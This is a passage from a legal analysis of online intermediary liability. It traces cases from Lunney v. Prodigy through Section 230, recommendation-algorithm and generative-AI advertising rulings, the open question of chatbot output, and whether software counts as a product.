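The first appeals court dismissed Lunney's case. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Company* (1998), Justice Bracken reasoned that Prodigy, like a telephone company, had published nothing. He also gave it the telegraph privilege, describing e-mail as "nothing but an updated version of the telegraph". Prodigy's software blocked certain swear words, but he did not think this made the company an editor. Editing requires judgment, he wrote, and "no computer program has such a capacity". That was a fair description of a word filter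 in 1998. Today a language model can usually tell a threat from a joke between friends, so a court relying on Bracken's reasoning would need to check what the service's software does.

In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999), New York's highest court agreed with the result. Judge Rosenblatt wrote that nobody wants or expects a telephone company to supervise conversations, and that e-mail was similar. Prodigy had not published the e-mail, and the privilege would protect it even if it had. The public would not benefit from a rule that made providers screen millions of private messages.

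Bulletin boards were a harder case because their operators could know more about what was on them. Some boards posted messages instantly, while others held them for someone to edit or reject. Prodigy had reserved the right to edit messages but did not normally do so, and blocking some vulgar words did not make it responsible for millions of messages it had no part in. The court found that Prodigy had not published the board messages either. It did not discuss whether the privilege would also cover them.

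Rosenblatt declined to say when a board operator might be a publisher, or whether the new federal statute applied to events in 1994. He thought it "plainly unwise to lurch prematurely into emerging issues" on a record that did not raise them. This kept the ruling on boards narrow but left the comparison with telephones flawed.

Fried had already attacked that comparison when Bracken made it. Telephone and telegraph companies had these protections because, as common carriers, they could not freely turn customers away. Prodigy was free to refuse customers and had itself denied being a common carrier. The Federal Communications Commission had also repeatedly held that internet providers were not common carriers. The facts of the case support Fried. Before Prodigy knew about the impostor, it had written to Lunney that it was closing his account over obscene and threatening material.

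Fried would have treated Prodigy as a distributor. Lunney would probably still have lost, since Prodigy did not know about the messages in advance, but distributor status would have mattered to a later victim who complained while a false statement was still online. English law was stricter on internet providers. The case summary *Anderson v New York Telephone Co* records that the High Court considered *Anderson* in *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), yet held that an internet provider redistributing public postings was a publisher at common law.

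Lunney also argued that Prodigy had been careless in opening the accounts. Rosenblatt replied that a duty to check millions of applicants would expose providers to limitless liability. Mirmira quotes a Prodigy security representative admitting that Prodigy was then the only online service that did not require a credit card. By October 1994, a month after the e-mail, it required one. The court was right to worry about a duty to investigate every applicant, but asking for a card number was a much smaller burden and might have made the impostor traceable.

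### How two rulings penalised moderation

Before *Lunney* reached the appeals courts, two trial courts had used the older distinction between publishers and distributors. CompuServe, another online service, carried a newsletter called *Rumorville*, and a competitor sued over statements in it. An outside firm managed the newsletter's forum, and CompuServe had no chance to review an issue before it went online. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a library. According to an extract in the online magazine *Phrack*, the test was whether CompuServe "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, and CompuServe won because it did not.

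Prodigy had marketed itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud. The firm sued for $200 million, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995). In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that scanned for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Ain said that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries, but that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control.

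Together, the two rulings made moderation legally risky. Prodigy's boards received 60,000 messages a day. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 10,000 was defamatory, or six a day. If moderators removed five, Prodigy would face a publisher's liability for the sixth. If it stopped moderating, all six would stay online, but it would be liable only for those it had reason to know about.

Ain anticipated this objection and answered that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. Some might have, but the subscription price would have had to cover claims as large as Stratton Oakmont's, which arose from a handful of posts on a service that received tens of thousands a day. A service that removed only obscenity would have become liable for financial gossip too.

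The ruling may also have rested on outdated facts. Prodigy said it had stopped reviewing messages manually long before the posts, but it gave Ain no documents to prove it. The record in *Lunney* later showed that Prodigy had abandoned its editorial efforts in January 1994. The parties settled, and Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had caused any injury, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported in December that, despite the settlement, Ain had refused to reconsider the ruling. By then, Congress was working on a statute that would overrule it.

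### Reading Section 230

Section 230 became law in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Its stated purposes include preserving a competitive internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and removing disincentives to develop filtering technology.

The best-known clause, (c)(1), covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". Nobody may treat that provider or user as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Three points of wording matter:

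- An interactive computer service, under (f)(2), is any service, system or software provider that lets multiple users reach a computer server. This covers Prodigy and nearly any website. Because (c)(1) also protects users, it can cover someone who forwards another person's e-mail.
- An information content provider, under (f)(3), is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A newspaper is therefore unprotected for its own online articles but protected for readers' comments beneath them.
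- The word "another" makes the protection depend on who produced the particular information, so the same company can have it for one paragraph of a page and lack it for the next.

Clause (c)(2) deals with moderation directly. Part (A) protects a service that voluntarily removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This applies even if the Constitution protects the material. Part (B) protects anyone who gives others the technical means to block such material. Fried points out that part (A)'s protection is arguably only qualified, because bad faith defeats it. Clause (c)(1) does not require good faith.

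Under subsection (e), Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added further exceptions for some claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. States may enforce laws consistent with the section, but (e)(3) bars liability under inconsistent ones.

Clause (c)(1) is broader than it needed to be to undo *Stratton Oakmont*. Congress could have done that by providing that moderating some messages does not make a service the publisher of the rest. The clause does not require a service to moderate at all, and nothing in its wording limits it to defamation.

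### What happens after a complaint

The breadth of (c)(1) became clear in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted ads on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack, telling buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received abuse and death threats. AOL removed the first post the day after he complained, but similar posts kept appearing, and AOL refused to publish a retraction.

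Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher. He said that once he had complained, AOL was like a bookshop that knew a book was defamatory, and should be liable as a distributor. The federal appeals court rejected this argument, holding that a distributor is a kind of publisher and that Section 230 bars claims over a service's decisions "whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content".

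The court also had practical reasons. Anyone unhappy with a post could complain, and the service would have to investigate quickly or risk a lawsuit. The safest response would be to delete the post, whether or not it was true. A service that monitored its boards would also learn about more problems, so liability based on knowledge would bring back some of the penalty for moderating. These serious concerns resemble Magruder's in *O'Brien*.

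But a telegraph clerk had to decide within minutes whether to send a message, and had nothing to remove once it was sent. A post can do more damage each day it stays online, and a service that receives a specific complaint can look at the specific page. On this point, AOL had a weaker claim to ignorance than Western Union did.

The wording gives some support to both sides. "Publisher" can include a distributor, as the court said. But Congress was responding to *Stratton Oakmont*, a dispute about whether Prodigy was a publisher *rather than* a distributor. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas favoured the narrower reading in a statement on *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*. He noted that the same 1996 Act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. Mirmira finds the text unclear but thinks *Zeran* arguably fits the purposes Congress listed.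 The narrower reading seems to fit the language slightly better, while the court's worries about complaints are a good reason to design a complaints procedure carefully.

Other courts followed *Zeran* and went further. AOL paid the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his reports and promoted them. When Drudge published an allegation that a White House aide had abused his spouse, a federal court held in 1998 that AOL was immune, though it made clear that it disliked the result. A Florida court held that Section 230 also barred a negligence claim by a mother who said AOL knew people were using its service to market child sexual abuse material. Mirmira concludes that Congress removed a disincentive to moderate but also removed every legal incentive to do so. This is fair for defamation and negligence claims, but federal criminal law still applied to services, and they still had commercial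 reasons to moderate.

### The copyright alternative

Because Section 230 excludes intellectual property, Congress needed another rule for copyright. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which it passed in 1998, is a set of safe harbours for different functions:

| Function | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Carrying an e-mail | Someone else starts the transmission, and the service neither chooses the recipients nor changes the content |
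| Caching | Keeping a temporary copy of a web page | The service leaves the copy unaltered and follows the original site's rules for updating it |
| Hosting | Storing a user's photographs | The service does not know of the infringement, does not profit directly from infringement it can control, and removes material promptly after a valid notice |
| Linking | Listing search results | Much the same as for hosting |

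A service must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, but it does not have to monitor what its users do. A user who thinks a removal was mistaken can send a counter-notice. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim that material is infringing can be liable for the resulting damage.

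Suppose a user posts a stolen photograph of a restaurant with a caption falsely claiming that the kitchen has rats. If the photographer sends a notice, the host has to remove the picture promptly to keep its protection from copyright liability. The restaurant owner can complain about the caption every day, but under *Zeran* the host can leave it up without becoming liable.

Section 512's distinction between carrying a message and storing it would transfer to defamation law better than its takedown procedure, since only a host can still act on the material after a complaint. A photographer can often show a host the original picture, but a host usually can't tell whether a claim about rats is true. Deleting whatever anyone complains about is also the safest course for a host under Section 512, and two weeks offline can defeat the purpose of a post about an election.

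### Company, function or conduct

A drafter can define the protected party by the kind of company it is, the function it performs or the way it behaves. Suppose one of these three kinds of rule covers Prodigy, which later adds software that rewrites customers' messages before sending them.

| Draft rule | Effect on Prodigy in 1994 | Effect once the software rewrites messages |
|---|---|---|
| An online service is not liable for defamation | Protects everything it does | Still protects it, even for a false accusation the software added |
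| Nobody is liable for transmitting another person's message unaltered | Protects the e-mail, but leaves stored board messages in doubt | Stops protecting rewritten messages, perhaps even if the software only corrected the spelling |
| A service is not liable for a post it removes within two days of a complaint | Protects it if it acts in time | Still protects it, though two days may be far too long if software can check a complaint in seconds |

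Definitions based on a kind of company are the easiest to apply at first. They work less well over time because companies take on new activities and their successors may do the same job without the old legal duties. The telegraph privilege belonged to utilities that had to accept messages. Prodigy had no such duty, but the New York courts extended the privilege to it anyway. A drafter who wants the duty to matter should make it an express condition of the protection.

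Defining protection by function works better for companies that do several things. In *Stern v. Delphi*, Goldman praises a court for asking which function an online service was performing in the dispute. But a list of functions can leave out a useful new one, as Section 512 would if a service did something that was neither hosting nor linking. That service would face ordinary liability until the legislature acted, which may be harsh, but at least someone would have to argue for extending the protection. Section 230(c)(1) is partly functional, since it applies only to information that comes from someone else. It has been much harder to apply to services that recommend or generate content, because it is less clear whose information it is.

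It is usually best to make a party's protection depend on its conduct, because this gives the party a reason to take care. But a poorly chosen test can discourage useful conduct. Ain attached more liability to Prodigy's moderation, which Congress wanted to encourage. Clause (c)(2)(A) protects removal done in good faith, a standard that courts can apply to filtering methods invented after 1996. A fixed deadline is clearer but can become too long as tools improve.

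For most AI services, a liability rule should probably use function to decide who can qualify for protection and conduct to decide who keeps it. The rule might protect a service that carries or stores a statement a customer wrote, but end protection for a stored statement if the service ignores a specific and credible complaint. It should also specify what happens when the service's own software changes the statement's meaning, since the customer may never have seen the words that caused the harm.

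## Deciding whether protection reaches a successor: Section 230, recommendation systems and generative AI

Even when a legislature words a protection carefully, courts have to decide whether it covers systems that nobody had in mind. Most of these disputes under Section 230 are about whether the harmful information came from "another" provider, or whether the service was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Courts have faced this question with websites that tell users what to write, feeds that choose what each person sees, and software that writes the text itself.

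### What counts as developing content

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. The site used the answers to filter searches and e-mail alerts, so a gay man would hear nothing about a room whose owner wanted only straight men. Two fair housing councils sued the site for discrimination.

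In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West, considered each of the site's functions separately. Roommates.com had no protection for its questions, because it had written them. It also had none for the profiles, because it had helped develop them by requiring answers, supplying the options and using the answers to hide listings. It kept its protection for an "Additional Comments" box, where some users asked for roommates of a particular race, because it had not suggested such requests and published the comments as written.

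Under Kozinski's test, a service develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". He rejected a broader meaning because nearly everything a website does could then count as developing content, which would leave nothing to protect. He also rejected limiting the word to content that a site creates alone, because that would ignore the statute's phrase "in part". Under his test, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or shortens it remains protected, but loses that protection by deleting "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork". He added that close cases should be decided for the website, or it would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

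Judge McKeown, dissenting in part with two colleagues, objected that menus and search filters are ordinary features of the web. She also thought the majority had confused whether the site was immune with whether it had broken housing law. This second objection raises a real difficulty, because a judge can't tell whether a feature contributed to the illegality without working out what was illegal, and an immunity defence is most useful if it ends a case before then. But the test transfers well to new technology, since a judge can ask what a system did to the harmful part of a message even if nobody had imagined the system in 2008.

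### When software picks the audience

A recommendation system predicts which posts a person will respond to and shows those first. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's messages to the people most likely to welcome them. The federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred the claim, because deciding how to distribute other people's material is what a publisher does. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), compares this to a newspaper editor's choice of where to put a story. A California case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, came out the same way, also in 2019. A site's automated recommendations had connected a user with a heroin dealer, and the user died of an overdose.

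The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but did not answer it. Relatives of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks said that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court held that Twitter had not aided an ISIS attack by running an algorithm that treated ISIS posts like any others. The claim against Google seemed to have the same weakness, so the Court saw no need to interpret Section 230.

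A year later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with *Force*. TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dare to choke oneself until fainting, and she died trying it. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment can protect. The appeals court reasoned that TikTok's selection was therefore its own speech and did not come from "another" provider, so Section 230 did not protect it.

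This reasoning is too broad. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is also its own expression, and Congress passed Section 230 so that online services would not be liable for users' posts the way a newspaper is for the letters it prints. Removing a post is also a choice, so the same reasoning could expose a service to liability for moderating, as happened to Prodigy in 1995.

A better argument for the result is that TikTok's software picked a reader for each message, which the bulletin boards of the 1990s did not do. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A false accusation is false whoever reads it, so a system that finds it more readers adds nothing to what makes it unlawful. But a dangerous dare is much worse when shown to a ten-year-old than to an adult, and TikTok's system selected one for a ten-year-old. Applied this way, Kozinski's test might protect a feed from most defamation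 claims and still allow some claims over what it shows to children.

Courts still disagreed about recommendation systems in August 2026, as two rulings described in the second part of Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) show. On August 5, federal judge Edward Davila in California declined to block a state law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. He compared a feed to a mirror of the user's interests and concluded that it was not the platforms' speech. The decision, which is on appeal, did not address Section 230, but its reasoning seems to favour protection. On August 6, a New Mexico court held that Section 230 does not cover a platform's product design, algorithms or engagement features.

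### From harmful posts to harmful features

Snapchat once had a filter that recorded the user's speed, and a reward system that encouraged young people to film themselves speeding. Parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued Snap. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply. The filter was dangerous whether or not anyone posted the video, and Snap could have made it safer without altering anything its users wrote.

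After *Lemmon*, plaintiffs had good reason to base their claims on a product's design instead of users' posts, but calling something a design defect is not enough by itself to avoid Section 230. In a 2024 case against YOLO, an anonymous messaging app, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide argued that anonymity was a product defect. The court barred that claim because the injury came from what other users had written.

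A jury considered the design theory in March 2026. It found Meta and Google liable for the depression and suicidal thoughts of a young woman who had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube, and ordered them to pay $6 million, according to News From The States. Meta then asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, Law360 reported in *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

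Weeks after the verdict, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a similar argument. The state had accused Meta of designing Instagram to induce compulsive use by children. Its complaint described about forty types of notification that are on by default, posts that vanish after a day, and an endless feed. It also described a deliberate delay between swiping for new posts and seeing them, which it compared to a slot machine.

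In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Justice Wendlandt of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court looked to the meaning of "publisher" in defamation law. She concluded that a claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the defendant liable for passing information to others and the harm comes from what the information says. The state's claim did not meet the second condition because it was "indifferent as to the content published", so Section 230 did not bar it. Section 230 also did not bar the state's claims about Meta's assurances that Instagram was safe, since those were Meta's own statements.

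Meta replied that an endless feed with nothing in it would addict nobody. This is true, but almost any complaint about a website depends on the site having content, so that cannot be enough to trigger the protection. A practical way to apply the court's distinction is to ask whether the plaintiff could prove the case without showing the jury any particular post. Massachusetts perhaps could, using the timing of notifications and Meta's internal studies. The plaintiffs in *Force* could not have left out Hamas's messages, and the girl's family in *Anderson* could not have left out the video. The *Anderson* claim might therefore have failed in Massachusetts, even though the Massachusetts and *Anderson* courts both ruled against the platforms.

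The legal scholar Eric Goldman writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits, or perhaps eliminates, Section 230 in Massachusetts. "Eliminates" seems too strong, because Wendlandt accepted the results of many cases that had barred claims over harassment, terrorism and sex trafficking. But Goldman is right that the distinction will be hard to apply at trial. A teenager who sleeps badly after hours on Instagram may be suffering from the endless feed, from cruel comments, or from both, and experts will disagree about how much each contributed. Many courts have not adopted the Massachusetts position, as Crowell & Moring note in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026).

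### Protection from paying or from standing trial

A company usually raises Section 230 at the start of a lawsuit by asking the judge to dismiss the claim. If the judge refuses, the company normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Courts allow an earlier appeal for rights that would be lost if the case went to trial, such as a right not to face trial.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court heard Meta's appeal immediately because it thought Section 230 conferred a right not to be sued. Subsection (e)(3) rules out both a "cause of action" and liability where a state law is inconsistent with the section. The court reasoned that the ban on causes of action would add nothing to the ban on liability unless it barred the lawsuit itself.

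Four months later, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, read the same words the opposite way in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which concerned similar claims by states, school districts and individuals. Judge Nguyen held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so Meta had to wait to appeal. She thought Congress might have repeated itself to be safe, and noted that its own report had listed the addition of this sentence among several "minor modifications". She wrote that Congress says so expressly when it wants to spare someone a trial. One antitrust statute, for example, grants a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

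About 2,400 lawsuits could then go ahead even though no appeals court had decided how far Section 230 bars them, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

The digital rights group EFF called the result absurd and contrary to the statute's wording. Its lawyer Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that smaller services, unlike Meta, cannot afford years of litigation and will take down users' posts to avoid it. Kozinski had likewise written in 2008 that Section 230 should spare websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

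The worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Trial judges can still dismiss weak claims at the outset or permit an early appeal. Immediate appeals are also slow. Meta's began in 2024 and ended in August 2026 without an answer. Still, a sentence in the 1996 statute could have settled the point. A law that protects AI companies should specify whether it spares them the cost of a trial or only the damages.

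### Moderating, promoting and writing

Federal trial judges in northern California have decided most of the early cases on Section 230 and generative AI. Their rulings differ depending on what the software did.

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that Section 230 still protected X even though it had used generative AI to moderate posts. This was a sensible extension, since removing a post with a language model is the same act as removing it with a list of banned words.

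On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on two lawsuits over Facebook ads for worthless Chinese shares. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses scammers had used in the ads complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted them. Seeborg dismissed the case, reasoning that the scammers alone had decided to fake the endorsements and that Meta's systems had only spread them.

The investors in *Bouck v. Meta*, who had lost money on the shares, complained instead that the scammers had made the ads with Meta's own software. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images from what the advertiser enters. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a Reuters journalist had asked it for an ad about making 10% a week. Its suggestions included an invitation to earn "steady weekly income with our proven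 system", though the journalist had written nothing like that. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a scammer's prompt, but held that the words were "still the creation of Meta".

*Bouck* drew on *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2024 decision from the Northern District of California about scam ads with fake endorsements from the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. Meta's tools had allegedly mixed and matched the scammers' pictures, text and video, and could add music and animation. The court let the case continue because the parties disagreed about whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the ads illegal. Meta had the burden of showing that Section 230 applied, and it had not done so from the complaint alone.

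*Bouck* is the stronger of the two decisions because "proven system" was a new promise, and false promises made the ads fraudulent. Background music does not make a false endorsement any more false, so a tool that merely makes an ad attractive resembles Kozinski's editor correcting the spelling. Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that optimizing an ad's appearance was enough to lose protection, which seems hard to reconcile with *Roommates.com*.

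Seeborg also considered whether Meta knew about the fraud. Meta answered that software, not people, reviewed most of its ads. Seeborg was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use the software. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman criticizes him for passing quickly over the question of when a machine "knows" something. Older cases do little to resolve this hard question. In 1940 Western Union's clerks could handle a libel without noticing it because they only counted the words. A program that writes an advertisement has to process its meaning, but this does not establish that the company running it knew of a fraud.

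The rulings in *Bouck* and *Forrest* did not establish that Meta was liable, because both judges had to assume that the allegations were true. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that bars certain state-law suits over falsehoods that lead people to buy securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, but the same argument brought their suit within the 1998 law. In July another ruling dismissed two similar cases on the same ground.

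### Whose words a chatbot produces

As of August 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. Crowell & Moring described the question that month as an issue of first impression, meaning one that courts had not yet settled. The rulings on Meta's advertising tools are the closest precedents.

AI companies have had reasons not to ask courts whether Section 230 protects them. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. An expert told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence would probably fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* notes that a company can sometimes win by showing that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, and then it has no reason to risk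 a bad precedent on Section 230. A company's decision not to raise the defence is therefore weak evidence of whether the law provides it.

The textual argument that chatbots fall outside the protection is that the company's model generates the words, so the company is responsible at least "in part" for creating them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, takes this view. He told The Washington Post in 2023 that a protected service must not have "contributed to the creation or development of the content" (quoted in Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar during oral argument in *Gonzalez*, according to GZERO Media.

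An article in the Daily Journal argues that if a false claim did not exist anywhere until a chatbot produced it, the company should not be able to defend itself by saying that the model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. The article also cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If rearranging words made them someone else's, human authors would not be responsible for what they write either.

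Most of the reasons for Section 230 do not support extending it to what a chatbot writes. Congress protected intermediaries on the understanding that a victim could still sue whoever wrote the message. When a chatbot invents an accusation, no person wrote it, so protecting the company would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Congress also wanted services to be able to remove bad posts without fear of liability, and holding a company liable for its model's own sentences does not discourage that. The concern about volume does apply to chatbots, because nobody can read millions of answers before users see them, but it is a better argument for tolerating some errors than for granting immunity.

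There are more plausible arguments for partial protection. The software providers covered by Section 230(f)(4) include those whose tools "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary of a web page is a digest. But this definition settles only who counts as a service, and protection also depends on who provided the information. Still, the definition suggests that Congress did not think a service became an author whenever its software condensed something.

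The user's part also matters, because somebody who tells a chatbot to write a false story about a neighbour has supplied the lie. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", as Reason reports. Under the present wording, sharing authorship would not help the company much, because a provider that creates content even "in part" loses protection. The user's role might help the company if the user dictated the accusation and the model only corrected the grammar.

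For this reason the legal scholar Jess Miers thinks generative AI will eventually need an immunity of its own. She told Reason that it is hard to justify making a company pay if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. A safe harbour of this kind is a better starting point than stretching Section 230, which does not require safeguards. But the definition of "reasonable safeguards" would have to be updated as models change, and the safe harbour would not help someone defamed by a chatbot's answer to an innocent question.

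Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, took the opposite approach and sought to exclude generative AI from the protection. Such an exclusion would remove the uncertainty about chatbots, but if it were worded to cover any service that uses generative AI, it could expose a website to liability even if the site used a model only to remove abusive posts, as X did in *Ryan*.

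### One search result, four ways

Suppose a forum user falsely writes that a dentist, Dana Reyes, overbills her patients. A local newspaper reported that the state board investigated Reyes in 2019 and cleared her. Someone types her name into a search engine, which might respond in several ways.

| What the search engine shows | Who supplied the damaging claim | Likely position under Section 230 |
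|---|---|---|
| A link to the forum post | The forum user | Protected |
| The forum user's sentence, word for word | The forum user | Protected |
| "One forum user accuses Reyes of overbilling" | The forum user, in the software's words | Probably protected, but untested |
| "Reyes lost her license for overbilling" | The search company's software | Probably unprotected |

Quoting protects the search company only if the quotation is fair. If the software quotes the newspaper as reporting that the board "investigated Reyes in 2019" and cuts off the rest, the omission causes the damage, even though every word comes from the newspaper. This is very close to Kozinski's example of the deleted "not", so the search company would probably lose its protection.

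The summary is the hardest case. Under *Roommates.com*, rewording an accusation without making it worse should be no different from shortening it. But Goldman points out that *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 covers only verbatim copying, so any new wording would be the company's own content. Reyes could also cite a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company that compiled files on people for sale. According to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the court treated the files as LiveRamp's own content. The *Roommates.com* reading seems better for a faithful summary, because the forum user is still the source of the harm and Reyes can still sue that person. The answer would change if the software wrote that "patients accuse Reyes", because it would have turned one anonymous accuser into several.

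The invented claim is an easier case because no other provider supplied it. A German court dealt with a similar case under German law after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, confused two Munich publishers with other companies and connected them to scams. None of the sources linked in the summaries made that connection. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, and issued a temporary injunction.

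Section 230 would not block Reyes's suit over the invented claim, but she would still have to prove that the statement was false and that the company had been at least negligent. The company might reply that it tests its software, warns users about mistakes and corrects errors when someone complains. A court would have to decide whether those precautions were enough.

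## Defining what is covered: software under product liability law

A liability rule must also define the thing whose failure makes somebody pay, which in product liability law is a "product". Courts and legislatures defined that word with cars, chairs and water heaters in mind, and for decades they mostly left software out. American judges are now changing this case by case, while the European Union has rewritten its definition for products that reach the market from December 9, 2026.

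### Three kinds of defect

Strict product liability requires a defect. New Jersey's statute, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey quoted in a case about risk-scoring software, recognizes three kinds: manufacturing defects, where a product departs from the maker's own specifications or from otherwise identical units; inadequate warnings; and defective design. If one bicycle has a badly crimped brake cable, that is a manufacturing defect. If the cable rubs against the frame on every bicycle of that model, that is a design defect. A manual that never mentions replacing the cable may be a warning defect.

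Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. If a badly made cable causes harm, the maker is liable however careful the factory was. In many states, the tests for design and warning defects come close to negligence. To prove a design defect, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. For warnings, courts consider what a reasonable maker would have told people.

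Copies of a program are normally identical, so most software defects are design defects. Defects in language models are harder to classify, because the same model can answer a question safely a thousand times and dangerously once. An injured person might argue that the dangerous answer departed from the developer's "performance standards", in New Jersey's wording, and was therefore a manufacturing defect. The developer would reply that every copy had the same small chance of giving that answer, so the defect is one of design. The distinction matters because a developer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if nobody knew how to build a safer model.

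### How software stayed outside

Strict liability covers products but not services, and software can resemble either. A program that a consultant writes for one client looks like a service, while a boxed copy from a shop looks like goods. In contract law, American courts often treated software as goods. A federal appeals court did so in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), comparing a program on a disk to an orchestra's performance on a compact disc. Treating software as goods gave buyers the implied promises of quality that come with goods, but sellers can disclaim those promises in writing and routinely did so in software licences.

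In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent some other customers a newer version. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software. Frank Primrose had lost in much the same way in 1894 over his telegram, although Western Union had at least offered him a more expensive message with more protection.

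Mortenson would have had trouble in tort as well. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer who loses only money when a product fails generally has to rely on the contract. The rule is sensible because a buyer and seller can bargain over that risk, unlike a stranger hit by a falling crane. When software failed in those years, people usually lost money or data and were seldom injured, so few had reason to ask a court whether software was a product. When a program built into a machine did cause an injury, as a car's brake software might, the machine was plainly a product and nobody needed to classify the code separately.

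### The mushroom guide and the landing chart

Courts also refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that strict liability did not apply to the ideas and expression in a book. It feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they knew.

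The same court had reached the opposite result on aeronautical charts. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner had crashed while approaching Las Vegas. Its chart showed the approach from above and from the side at very different scales, but the two drawings appeared to match. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it held a chart publisher strictly liable for accurately reproducing a faulty government landing procedure.

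The *Winter* court explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested in passing that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

This distinction is not very convincing. A forager relies on a field guide much as a pilot in cloud relies on a chart, and neither can easily check the information. The worry about free expression is the better reason for the result in *Winter*. That worry is weaker for a program that calculates a dose or steers a car, since holding its maker liable is unlikely to stop anyone from sharing an opinion.

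### When the software deals with people directly

In 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, considered the Public Safety Assessment, a formula New Jersey courts used to estimate whether a defendant would abscond or endanger the community if released before trial. Days after a court released a man, he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation responsible for the formula.

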